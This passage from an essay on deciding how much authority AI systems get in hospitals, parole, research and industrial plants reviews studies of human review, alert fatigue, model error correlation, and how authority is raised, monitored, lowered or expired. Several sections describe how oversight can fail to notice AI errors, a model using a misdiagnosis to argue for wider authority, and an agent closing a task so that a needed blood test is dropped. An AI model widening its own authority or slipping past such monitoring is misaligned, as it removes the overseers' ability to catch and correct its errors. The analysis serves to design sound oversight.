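| – where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI advice usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The last two rows suggest why. People who were better than the AI at a task could tell which of its suggestions to use, while people who were worse often overrode good advice or accepted bad advice. Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person, so these results don't settle whether to remove people when the AI is better.

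The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved language models and none involved current ones. Better models would move more tasks into the last row. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better.

### Alerts that people stop reading

People can also give a system too little weight. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts are gates, but they become unread advice if doctors dismiss nearly all of them by reflex.

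Many overrides are appropriate, though. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 52.6% of them. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. The figure was 92% for alerts about allergies but 12% for advice on adjusting doses for patients with poor kidney function. The overall override rate alone would not have shown that the allergy alerts needed fixing and that clinicians needed to take the kidney alerts more seriously.

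Showing fewer alerts and grading them better seems to help. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction alerts. One sorted them into severity levels that looked and behaved differently, and the other displayed them all the same way.

| Alerts accepted | Graded by severity | All displayed alike |
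|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate for the most severe alerts is not evidence of better judgement, because the first hospital's software did not let doctors override them. The moderate alerts are more informative because doctors could still reject them. But the study compared only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, and a higher acceptance rate is an improvement only if the alerts were right.

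### Graded advice at Penda Health

Korom and colleagues (2025) tested graded alerts from a language model in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record in the background while the clinician filled it in. It responded at set points in the visit, such as after the clinician entered a diagnosis.

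- Green meant that it had no concerns, and the clinician saw only a tick.
- Yellow meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could choose to read.
- Red meant a possible safety problem, which the clinician had to look at before going on.

The clinician always made the final decision. Green and yellow were clearly advisory, while red came close to blocking the clinician, who could still proceed after reading the message.

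The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with those who did not. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and about one treatment error avoided for every 14.

Switching the tool on was not enough to produce these results. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. (The software also generated alerts for the comparison group but did not display them.) Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool, measured how they used it and sent colleagues to encourage them. The share fell to about 20% in that group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

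A fifth of visits still ended in red, so clinicians were evidently not accepting all of the tool's advice. The published rates don't show whether they were right to reject it in those visits. Raters also judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Among patients whom the clinics later contacted, 3.8% in the AI group said they did not feel better, against 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Penda and PATH, a global health organisation, planned a randomised trial to measure patients' outcomes directly.

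Unlike most advisory systems, AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written, so it never provides a ready-made answer to sign.

### Having the person decide first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it, and they accepted wrong advice less often. They also liked those designs less, so an organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction will tend to choose the kind that people rely on too much.

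Deciding first can make people resist good advice too. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

The design therefore pays only if the bad advice it stops outweighs the good advice it wastes. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right. Suppose that deciding first lowers the rate at which people follow wrong advice by *w*, and the rate at which they follow right advice by *r*. If people who reject wrong advice get the answer right, and people who reject right advice get it wrong, accuracy improves when

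(1 − a) × w > a × r

When advice is right 90% of the time, getting people to follow wrong advice 30 percentage points less often adds 3 correct decisions per 100. If they also follow right advice 2 points less often, they lose 1.8 correct decisions per 100, and the design is still worthwhile. If they follow right advice 5 points less often, they lose 4.5, and the design does harm. As the AI becomes more accurate, the case for people deciding before they see its advice gets weaker.

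With a language model, whether the AI or the person answers first may matter less than what happens afterwards. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Either way, the AI then wrote a comparison showing where the two opinions agreed and differed. Average accuracy was 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The comparison gave clinicians something specific to check, but neither order protects against an error that the clinician and the AI share, because the comparison then has no disagreement to show.

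### Measuring whether reviewers are reviewing

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers notice them. Airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, then displays a message to the screener that the image was a test. A hospital could add a few wrong drafts to the renewals its doctors review and withdraw each one automatically after the doctor responds.

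Suppose that doctors catch 24 of 40 planted errors. Their observed catch rate is 60%, and the true rate is probably between 45% and 74%. The catch rate is the quantity *c* in the earlier calculation of whether review is worthwhile, and organisations tend to guess it if they don't measure it. But if the planted errors are more obvious than the system's real mistakes, the doctors will look more vigilant than they are.

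Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, because people often miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As an advisory system improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them.

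Planted errors don't help with the cases a system screens out, because the reviewer never sees those cases. Someone has to check a random sample of them. If a recruiter reads 50 of the 490 rejected CVs at random and finds 3 people worth interviewing, the tool has probably overlooked about 29, although the true number could be from 10 to 79. The recruiter should read the rejected CVs mixed in with shortlisted ones and without the scores, so that the tool's assessment doesn't influence this check too.

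Sampling measures how well the tool screens, but it doesn't make the other 440 rejections human decisions. Under the UK's draft guidance, those rejections would still lack meaningful human involvement.

### When to inform instead

An organisation can also have the system supply only facts, without a recommendation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two approaches in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, using 27 pilots in a flight simulator with ice forming on the aircraft. One display showed pilots where the ice was, and another showed them what to do about it. Both helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, and worst with the one that gave commands.

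Withholding the answer may also help people keep their skills. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, gave people either a recommendation with an explanation or the explanation alone. Only those given the explanation alone, who had to work out the answer themselves, learned anything. An organisation that relies on its staff to catch a system's errors benefits when they keep learning.

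Informing is the better choice when the system's facts are more reliable than its conclusions, the person knows relevant things that the record does not contain, and there is time to think. For the psychiatrist choosing an antidepressant, for example, software can reliably list the drugs and doses the patient has tried, but the patient's reasons for stopping one may only come up in conversation. Advising is better when people can't make good use of the raw facts, as with a junior doctor facing a rare disease or an engineer facing 20,000 field reports. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with advice than without it, and withholding the red alerts would have given up that benefit.

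A system that only informs still influences the decision, because someone or something has to select the facts. If a language model summarises a patient's history and leaves out a fall, the doctor may prescribe a sedative even though the model recommended nothing. This influence is harder to detect than a recommendation because the doctor has nothing to disagree with. SCHUFA supplied only a credit score, but for most loan applicants with a low score, no other fact affected the decision.

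For routine decisions, a hospital can reduce the problem by having clinicians choose the list of facts in advance, so that the software displays the same items in the same order for every patient and marks any that are missing. When the relevant facts differ from case to case, the hospital can instead give two groups of doctors the same cases with summaries from different models. If one group prescribes sedatives much more often than the other, the summaries are affecting treatment, and the hospital should assess the summariser as an adviser.

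## When a system judges better than professionals

Under the basic rule, a hospital may let software enforce a maximum dose but only advise on a diagnosis, because nobody can write down a criterion for a correct diagnosis. But a patient wants the right diagnosis, and she might reasonably find it odd that doctors have the final say if a system is right more often than they are. The most serious objection to grading authority by formalisability is that authority should follow measured accuracy instead.

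Keeping a more accurate system in an advisory role can also make results worse. In the 106 experiments on people working with AI, people paired with a system more accurate than they were did worse on average than the system alone.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. For each one, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable, and used the count to predict whether the offender would succeed on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

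In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing professionals' predictions with those of formulas, and in every one the formula did at least as well. By 1996 there were 136 usable studies, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to business failure and football results. Grove and Meehl reviewed them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), counting a gap of roughly 50% against 60% correct as a clear difference. Formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, professionals were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were about even, although the professionals usually had more information. In the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

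Many of the formulas still relied on professional judgement for their inputs. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients would respond to electroshock therapy used psychiatrists' own ratings, some of them vague. Among the 139 patients who did not improve, the scale was right about 85% of the time and the psychiatrists about 49%. In a 1970 study of 29 clinicians, an equation fitted to each clinician's ratings predicted patients' diagnoses better than that clinician did. Unlike the clinicians, the equations weighed the facts the same way every time.

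Professionals often reply that they notice exceptions that a formula misses. Meehl gave the example of an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the equation. But most exceptions that professionals claim to see are much less clear than a broken leg. If the answer is yes or no, the clinician and the formula can differ in accuracy only on the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 20 cases out of 100, the clinician has to be right in at least 11 of the 20 to be more accurate. Clinicians are rarely more accurate than the formula, so their departures from it must usually do more harm than good. Grove and Meehl accepted that a few clear-cut overrides might still improve accuracy, but knew of no study that had tested this.

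These formulas are explicit, but nobody can tell at the time of the decision whether their predictions are wrong. On the day a prisoner is released, nobody can check whether he will reoffend, even though anyone can confirm that he has 14 favourable factors. Current AI systems strengthen the objection, because they perform well on tasks for which nobody has even written a formula.

### Choosing experiments

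One such task is deciding which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the baseline.

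The main measure compares how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

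There is no agreed criterion for a good next experiment, and two experts would often choose differently, so by the usual test the choice needs professional judgement. A program can still score the final result, and this makes it possible to measure who chooses better. On these problems, the model chose better.

The average hides a weakness, though. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A laboratory could reasonably let a model choose its experiments but require a repeat run before anyone relies on a result.

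### Diagnosis

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared the diagnoses that OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians proposed from the records of 79 patients at a Boston emergency department. Two other physicians judged whether each list of possible diagnoses included the right one or something very close. They were not told which lists came from the model, and could rarely tell.

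| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage and by three at admission. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the version that *Science* published in April 2026 covers 76 cases and has similar results at triage, 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. The model dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

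Microsoft's MAI-DxO showed a larger gap in October 2026. It has one language model play five doctors, including one who challenges the others. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 36% for doctors who were allowed to look things up. One patient kept falling and had bleeding gums. GPT-5 on its own pursued a nerve disorder, while MAI-DxO connected the gums with past stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) noted that the doctors were generalists and the consultations were simulated. A generalist would normally consult a specialist about such a patient, so the comparison probably overstates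 the gap in a real hospital.

The apparent size of the gap also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of cases that normally run to about 1,080. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, but its first choice was right in 12%. A list of ten is useful to a doctor looking for ideas. A system that starts treatment on its own authority has to act on one diagnosis, so a hospital should use first-choice accuracy when deciding how much authority to give it.

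A correct diagnosis is only part of the decision. Peter Brodeur warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might identify the disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. Emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs attention first and who can go home, and the comparison did not measure how well the model would do that.

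### Judgements with no later answer

Accuracy is meaningful only if there is a right answer that someone eventually observes, and for some judgements there never is. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten scientific peer-review criteria by whether anyone can establish the right answer when the decision is made.

| Right answer at the time of the decision | Criteria |
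|---|---|
| Relatively reliable | Complete reporting |
| Limited | Technical correctness, adequate methods, coverage of earlier work, reproducibility, ethics |
| Unavailable | Novelty, significance, fit with the journal or conference, clarity |

Later evidence can settle some of these judgements, as when other laboratories fail to reproduce a result, but it doesn't settle a paper's significance in the same way. A conference could count citations five years later, but a paper can attract citations because it is fashionable or because it is wrong. AI reviewers have the same problem, since their developers train and test them on human reviews, which also have no correct answers to check them against.

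The same difficulty affects some medical results that look like measures of accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues also tested an early version of o1 on five cases about what to do next for a patient. Its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference material. The marking scheme came from a panel of 25 physicians, so the score measures the model's agreement with those physicians, not how patients fared.

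Even when outcomes exist, people may see only some of them. Burgess could study only offenders who had been on parole. Nobody knows how the prisoners the board kept in prison would have behaved, so we can only guess how accurate the formula would be for them. A bank that wants to know whether software picks borrowers better than its staff do has the same problem with the applicants it turned down.

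The accuracy objection fails where there is no answer to observe, but this doesn't help the professionals much. Without an answer, nobody can measure how well either the software or the experts judge significance, and the NeurIPS trials showed how much the experts disagree. Wang and colleagues conclude that expertise alone should not exempt a judgement from checking, challenge and possible reversal. The lack of an answer is therefore a reason to limit what any one person or program can decide alone.

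### Errors that models share

A system can be more accurate on average and still fail in a more dangerous pattern. A systematic error in a widely used model affects patients in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's mistake affects only that doctor's patients. A second opinion from a different model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

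In an invented example, a doctor misdiagnoses 10% of patients and a model misdiagnoses 6%. Each patient gets two opinions, and if they disagree, further tests reveal the right answer. A patient is therefore misdiagnosed only when both opinions are wrong in the same way.

| Two opinions from | Assumption | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two doctors | Independent errors | 10% × 10% = 1% |
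| Two models | The second is wrong in half of the cases where the first is | 6% × 50% = 3% |
| One doctor and one model | Independent errors | 10% × 6% = 0.6% |

A single model does better than a single doctor, but two models do worse than two doctors, and a doctor paired with a model does best. That advantage depends on the doctor forming an opinion before seeing the model's answer. Real doctors' errors aren't independent either, because doctors learn from the same textbooks. Models learn from those textbooks too, so a hospital would have to measure how often its doctors and the model make the same errors.

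Shared errors can also distort the accuracy figures. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This result is less alarming given that 20 firms that all ranked applicants perfectly for the same job would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. Exclusion is unjust when the shared ranking is wrong, and the exclusion rate alone cannot show whether it is.

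Shared errors are a good reason to check a system's results for each group of patients and to keep some people who can judge cases independently, but they don't show that the less accurate judge should make the decision.

### Reasons and responsibility

Another reply is that some decisions need someone who can explain and take responsibility for them. These are separate requirements, and neither always means that a person must make the decision.

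An institution can be responsible for a decision that no employee made. Li and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger they could claim a discount after the trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument.

Reasons matter to the person affected by a decision because one of them may be false. A prisoner who learns that the board refused parole over an assault can point out that another man with the same name committed it. But correcting the mistake helps only if the stated reason influenced the decision, and experts' explanations don't always reliably show what did. The 29 clinicians whose own equations outperformed them weighed the same facts inconsistently, so a tidy account of any one judgement may have been put together afterwards. Language models can also give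 reasons that had little to do with their answers. With software, though, an organisation can delete the assault from the record and run the case again to see whether the answer changes, which it can't do with a parole board that has already read the record.

Insisting on a human decision can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the difference at triage in the published emergency study held in practice, leaving the diagnosis to the better physician would mean about 118 fewer correct or nearly correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Grove and Meehl wrote that using the less accurate method for such decisions is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They dismissed the view that formulas rob patients of dignity. A doctor can use statistics to choose a treatment and still explain it kindly. A doctor who prefers a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting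 their own feelings before the patient's health.

Accountability requires someone who will hear a complaint and has the power to change the result. If a decision is easy to reverse, that person can review it afterwards. An appeal is useless once a leg has been amputated, so someone answerable has to review that decision before the operation, even if the system is usually right.

### Choices that set the goal

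Accuracy also cannot settle what a decision should aim for. Li and colleagues argue that even if machines do all the routine checking, people have to authorise and revise the purposes the machines serve. Parole shows where the prediction ends. Suppose a formula gives a prisoner a 15% chance of reoffending, and everyone accepts the figure. The board still has to decide how bad it is to release someone who reoffends compared with detaining someone who would not have. If it considers a bad release *k* times as bad, and *p* is the chance of reoffending, it should release the prisoner when

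k × p < 1 − p, or p < 1 / (k + 1)

He goes free at *k* = 4, where the limit is 20%, but stays in prison at *k* = 9, where it is 10%. A better formula would estimate *p* more accurately but would not help determine *k*.

TasteVal also set the models' goal by giving them a score to improve on each problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version. The benchmark did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

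This reply is sound, but it protects less professional authority than it might seem. A legislature or parole board can set *k* once, as policy, and let the formula apply it to thousands of prisoners. When the goal varies from case to case, the professional often isn't the one who should choose it. Suppose a patient must choose between surgery, with a small risk of death, and drugs, with years of side effects. The patient bears the result, so a surgeon's skill in predicting those outcomes doesn't entitle the surgeon to decide which the patient should prefer.

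### Three kinds of judgement

When people say that a task "needs judgement", they may mean that the answer will only emerge later, that experts disagree and no answer will ever emerge, or that the law requires a person to decide. The strength of the accuracy objection depends on which of these they mean.

| Why the task "needs judgement" | Example | Can better accuracy justify more authority? |
|---|---|---|
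| The outcome is observable later | Diagnosing an emergency patient | Yes, if the hospital measures it on its own patients |
| Experts disagree and no later answer exists | Rating a paper's significance | No, because nobody can measure it |
| The law reserves the decision to a person | Refusing treatment as medically unnecessary in California | Only if the law changes |

The objection largely succeeds for the emergency diagnosis. The final diagnosis is the reference that was missing at triage, so the hospital can calibrate the system much like any statistical gate. If the system proves more accurate than the doctors, including on the diseases that kill quickly, its diagnosis could stand unless a doctor overrides it. Doctors should override it when they know something that isn't in the record, such as a smell of alcohol or a frightened relative's story. The hospital can then compare the overrides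 with the final diagnoses to see whether they help. Irreversible treatment still needs a separate decision.

Testing cannot justify giving the system more authority to judge a paper's significance, but the reviewers' authority doesn't rest on demonstrated accuracy either. Wang and colleagues suggest separating criticism from scoring. In one arrangement, an AI system writes the critique and people assess it before forming their own views. In the other, people write the critique, and the AI system assigns the score that best fits it and looks for unsupported claims. An editor sees the results of both and decides. They have tried this on a single paper, which shows that it can work in practice but not that it leads to better decisions.

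An insurer has to leave the decision to refuse treatment to a licensed professional, however accurate its software is. If software wrongly refused fewer patients than doctors did, the legislators who wrote this rule would have a reason to reconsider it, but they might keep it because the insurer profits from refusals and controls the software. Meanwhile, the insurer can use a more accurate system to warn the professional that a refusal looks wrong.

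## Raising, lowering and withdrawing authority

When a hospital gives a system more authority because it has performed well, the evidence comes from one version of the model, used on one mix of patients, under one written rule and with particular people checking it. All of these can change. The supplier may update the model, the hospital may open a children's ward, a new guideline may lower a dose limit, or the pharmacist who checked the output may leave. A pharmacist who stays may get worse at catching mistakes after months of rarely doing the work unaided.

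### Lapses and changes of level

Under Tan's procedure, an arrangement is "not ready" while the organisation lacks something needed to operate it, and staff do the work without AI. A working arrangement can become "not ready" even though the task still requires the same type of arrangement. The software that drafts medicine lists for discharge letters illustrates this difference between readiness and type.

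| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The only pharmacist authorised to handle rejected drafts leaves | The gate still suits the task, but it is not ready |
| Nobody is monitoring whether the mix of patients has changed | Not ready |
| The supplier releases a new model | The old calibration no longer applies, and the hospital has to repeat it |
| The ward puts its paper charts on the computer, and someone builds a sound verifier | The type changes, because the verifier can replace the statistical gate |

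Once the hospital authorises another pharmacist, the software can resume at its old level, because the vacancy provided no evidence about how well it works. If the hospital treated the vacancy as a demotion, it would have to justify the software's authority again for no reason. It would be worse to treat a run of serious errors as a lapse, because the hospital might then restore the software's authority as soon as the paperwork was complete.

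Updating the model matters less where a sound verifier checks its output, because the verifier's guarantee still holds, though a worse model will leave staff with more rejected work.

### Earning a higher level

*HAIF* allows a task to move up a tier only on evidence from the tier below. The team must complete at least three work cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3. The error rate must stay below the tier's threshold, with no critical errors, and the team must confirm that it has the staff for the next tier's checks. With two-week cycles, moving from Tier 1 to Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks.

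Cycles measure time, however, so a team can complete many of them without seeing much evidence. Suppose the AI writes five test scripts per cycle. At Tier 3's starting sample of 20%, people would check eight scripts in eight cycles. If all eight were correct, the team could rule out only error rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence. *HAIF* describes its thresholds as estimates that still need calibration. A team would do better to set a minimum number of checked cases.

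In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises widening an agent's authority one step at a time and separately for each kind of action. Hundreds of successful service restarts are not evidence that the same agent can safely replace the passwords and keys that other systems rely on. Before collecting evidence, the team should decide how large a rise in failures would make the next step unacceptable, then work out how many cases it needs to detect a rise of that size.

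The team may never have enough cases to judge the risk of rare disasters. If it could tolerate one disaster in 1,000 uses, it would need about 3,000 uses without one to be reasonably confident that the agent met that limit, which would take 25 years at ten uses a month. Jarmak would permanently require human approval for irreversible actions with widespread effects when the record cannot justify the risk. That is sensible when the agent's track record is the only evidence. But a team might also be able to build a sound verifier, which under Tan's procedure can justify more authority without a long record of successes.

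### Why results under review can mislead

A system can look good under review because people are correcting its mistakes. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after fixing the time period or the target. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would make those errors if it worked alone.

Let *f* be the share of outputs in which reviewers correct an error, and *c*, as before, the share of errors they catch. The system's own error rate is

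e = f / c

If reviewers correct 3% of a system's outputs and catch 75% of its errors, the system gets 4% wrong and 1% of the finished work is still wrong. A team that judges the system by the finished work would expect a 1% error rate after removing the review, but the actual rate would be 4%.

Counting corrections is better, but the count still depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. If their catch rate falls from 75% to 50%, they will correct 2% of outputs instead of 3%, and the system will seem to have improved. The team therefore needs a separate estimate of the catch rate, *c*, for example from planted errors. To keep reviewers in practice, *HAIF* schedules periods of work without AI for any type of task at Tier 2 or above. In its invented software team, a developer realises they have not written a unit test from scratch in three months.

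The cases may also get harder after promotion. Suppose the system gets 0.5% of routine cases and 8% of complex ones wrong, and that staff have been giving it only routine cases. If it then handles everything, and a fifth of cases are complex, its error rate will be

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%

which is four times the rate that earned the promotion. The organisation can either limit the new authority to routine cases or first run the system on every case without letting its output take effect. Another intermediate step is to let the output take effect while people still review all of it afterwards, as in the second phase of Utah's pilot. This shows how the system performs when nobody corrects it first, but it suits only errors that people can still put right.

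### Lowering authority

*HAIF* makes demotion faster than promotion. A team lowers the tier immediately after a critical error, after two consecutive cycles above the error threshold, or when it no longer has enough people to do the checks. Any member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. *HAIF* argues that demotion should be easy because pressure to deliver pushes authority upward.

In some settings authority has to change within minutes. *ADMITBench* gives each model that advises on an industrial plant one of three levels of authority:

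- A0: it may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but not issue instructions that change the plant.
- A1: it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve.
- A2: it may propose actions from a predefined set and within a fixed operating range.

Conditions at the plant or site policy can narrow this authority during an episode, but the model cannot widen it by describing a broader action as necessary. Holding, verifying and escalating all count as valid actions, and a proposal that exceeds the model's authority gets no overall score, however good the diagnosis. In one test on a distillation column, the model lacks the authority to act directly and passes only if it escalates.

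The ban on a model raising its own authority is sound, because a model that has misdiagnosed a fault will use the same misdiagnosis to justify having more authority. The ban can cause harm if the plant needs a fast response and nobody is available to approve one. Engineers who want the system to act in such an emergency should grant that authority in advance, with a trigger that the model does not control. *ADMITBench* evaluates proposals offline and so far covers two plants, both modelled by the same project, so it provides no evidence that narrowing authority makes a working plant safer.

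In medicine, Liu and Liu call for controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend a system's actions when the conditions that support those actions fail. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026) works out the details for agents that follow a patient over a long period. In their example, a patient on warfarin is travelling when a routine blood test is due. The agent postpones the test, continues the approved dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range, and closes the task. Each step may be reasonable, but closing the task can remove the only reminder that the patient still needs a test.

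Liu and Liu would have a separate program track the unfinished test. If the deadline is approaching and nobody has confirmed an appointment, the program automatically stops the agent from postponing the test or changing the dose, though the agent may still contact the patient and make recommendations. The limit has to apply early enough for a clinician to understand the case and act. A better test result alone would not restore the agent's authority. A clinician has to grant it again, for a stated purpose and period, after confirming that monitoring is back in place.

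Nobody has yet tested this scheme on patients, and the right thresholds are unknown. If the thresholds are set too cautiously, clinicians will get so many requests that they start approving them out of habit. Liu and Liu also warn that restricting an agent can do harm where no clinician is available to take over.

### Giving each grant an expiry date

Rules for lowering an AI system's authority work only if someone notices when they apply. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) therefore has cybersecurity teams put an expiry date on every grant of authority. The team keeps a table with one row per workflow, which records what the AI may do, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and what would lead the team to reopen the decision.

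One invented row covers an AI agent that cleans up old firewall rules. The agent may switch off a rule that nothing has used for 90 days, because staff can switch it back on, but an engineer must approve each permanent deletion. The network security lead is accountable. If the clean-up causes even one outage, that is a reason to require approval for switching rules off too. Two quarters without incident are a reason to let the agent delete rules within set limits. The row expires after six months.

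When a row expires, the AI has to get a person's approval for every action it used to take alone, including reading data. Zeltser intends this to be inconvenient, so that the accountable person promptly renews, changes or withdraws the grant. A renewal has to be based on the AI's recent record in that workflow. A significant change of model also reopens the decision before the expiry date.

Expiry dates are a good safeguard against forgotten permissions, but falling back to human approval when a permission expires does not suit every system. If several busy workflows expire on the same day, staff may approve hundreds of actions without reading them, so it makes sense to stagger the dates. Human approval is also no use if the permission lapsed because the only qualified approver left. If the system's job is to catch errors, withdrawing its authority can remove protection. When a hospital's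 approval of its table of maximum doses expires, pharmacists should check doses by hand until someone renews it.

### How long a rise in errors can go unnoticed

Suppose the hospital approved its medicine-list gate at an error rate of 1%. Pharmacists audit a random sample of 100 accepted lists each month and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. While the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once every four and a half years.

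If the error rate jumps to 3%, the chance of an alarm in any one month is only 35%. The chance that the rise is still unnoticed after *n* months is

0.647ⁿ

which is 27% after three months and 7% after six. The hospital has to wait seven months for a 95% chance of noticing. The gate sends out about 1,170 lists a month, so by then about 160 more patients would have received a wrong list than at the approved rate.

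| Lists audited a month | Errors that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Months for a 95% chance of noticing | Pharmacist hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.5 years | 7 | 33 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 year | 4 | 33 |
| 300 | 8 | 7 years | 3 | 100 |
| 500 | 11 | 6 years | 2 | 167 |

Tripling the audit shortens the wait from seven months to three, but takes about 800 more pharmacist hours a year. Lowering the alarm threshold to three errors shortens the wait to four months without increasing the routine audit. That is probably the better choice if an alarm only leads pharmacists to check another 200 lists, but it would be a poor one if every alarm automatically took the software out of use.

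The figures hold only if the auditors catch every error. If they miss half, a 3% error rate looks like 1.5%, and under the four-error rule the hospital would have to wait nearly four years for a 95% chance of noticing.

### Other signs of drift

Some warning signs appear sooner because nobody has to establish which outputs were wrong. One is a rise in rejected cases. If the gate's acceptance rate falls from 70% to 60%, the hospital will see it within a month, because the software drafts about 1,670 lists a month and chance rarely moves the rate by more than two or three percentage points. Pharmacists would also spend about 56 more hours a month on rejected drafts. Tan requires organisations to report the acceptance rate of a statistical gate, but a steady rate is only mildly reassuring, since the gate may be accepting more bad drafts and fewer good ones.

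If reviewers override a system more often, the system may be getting worse, the cases may have changed, or a new member of staff may disagree with the old criterion. Reading a sample of the overridden cases should show which. Overrides may fall because the system has improved or because reviewers have stopped checking its work, and planting errors would show whether they are still checking. An organisation that gives systems more authority based on their approval rate alone will tend to favour those that nobody is checking.

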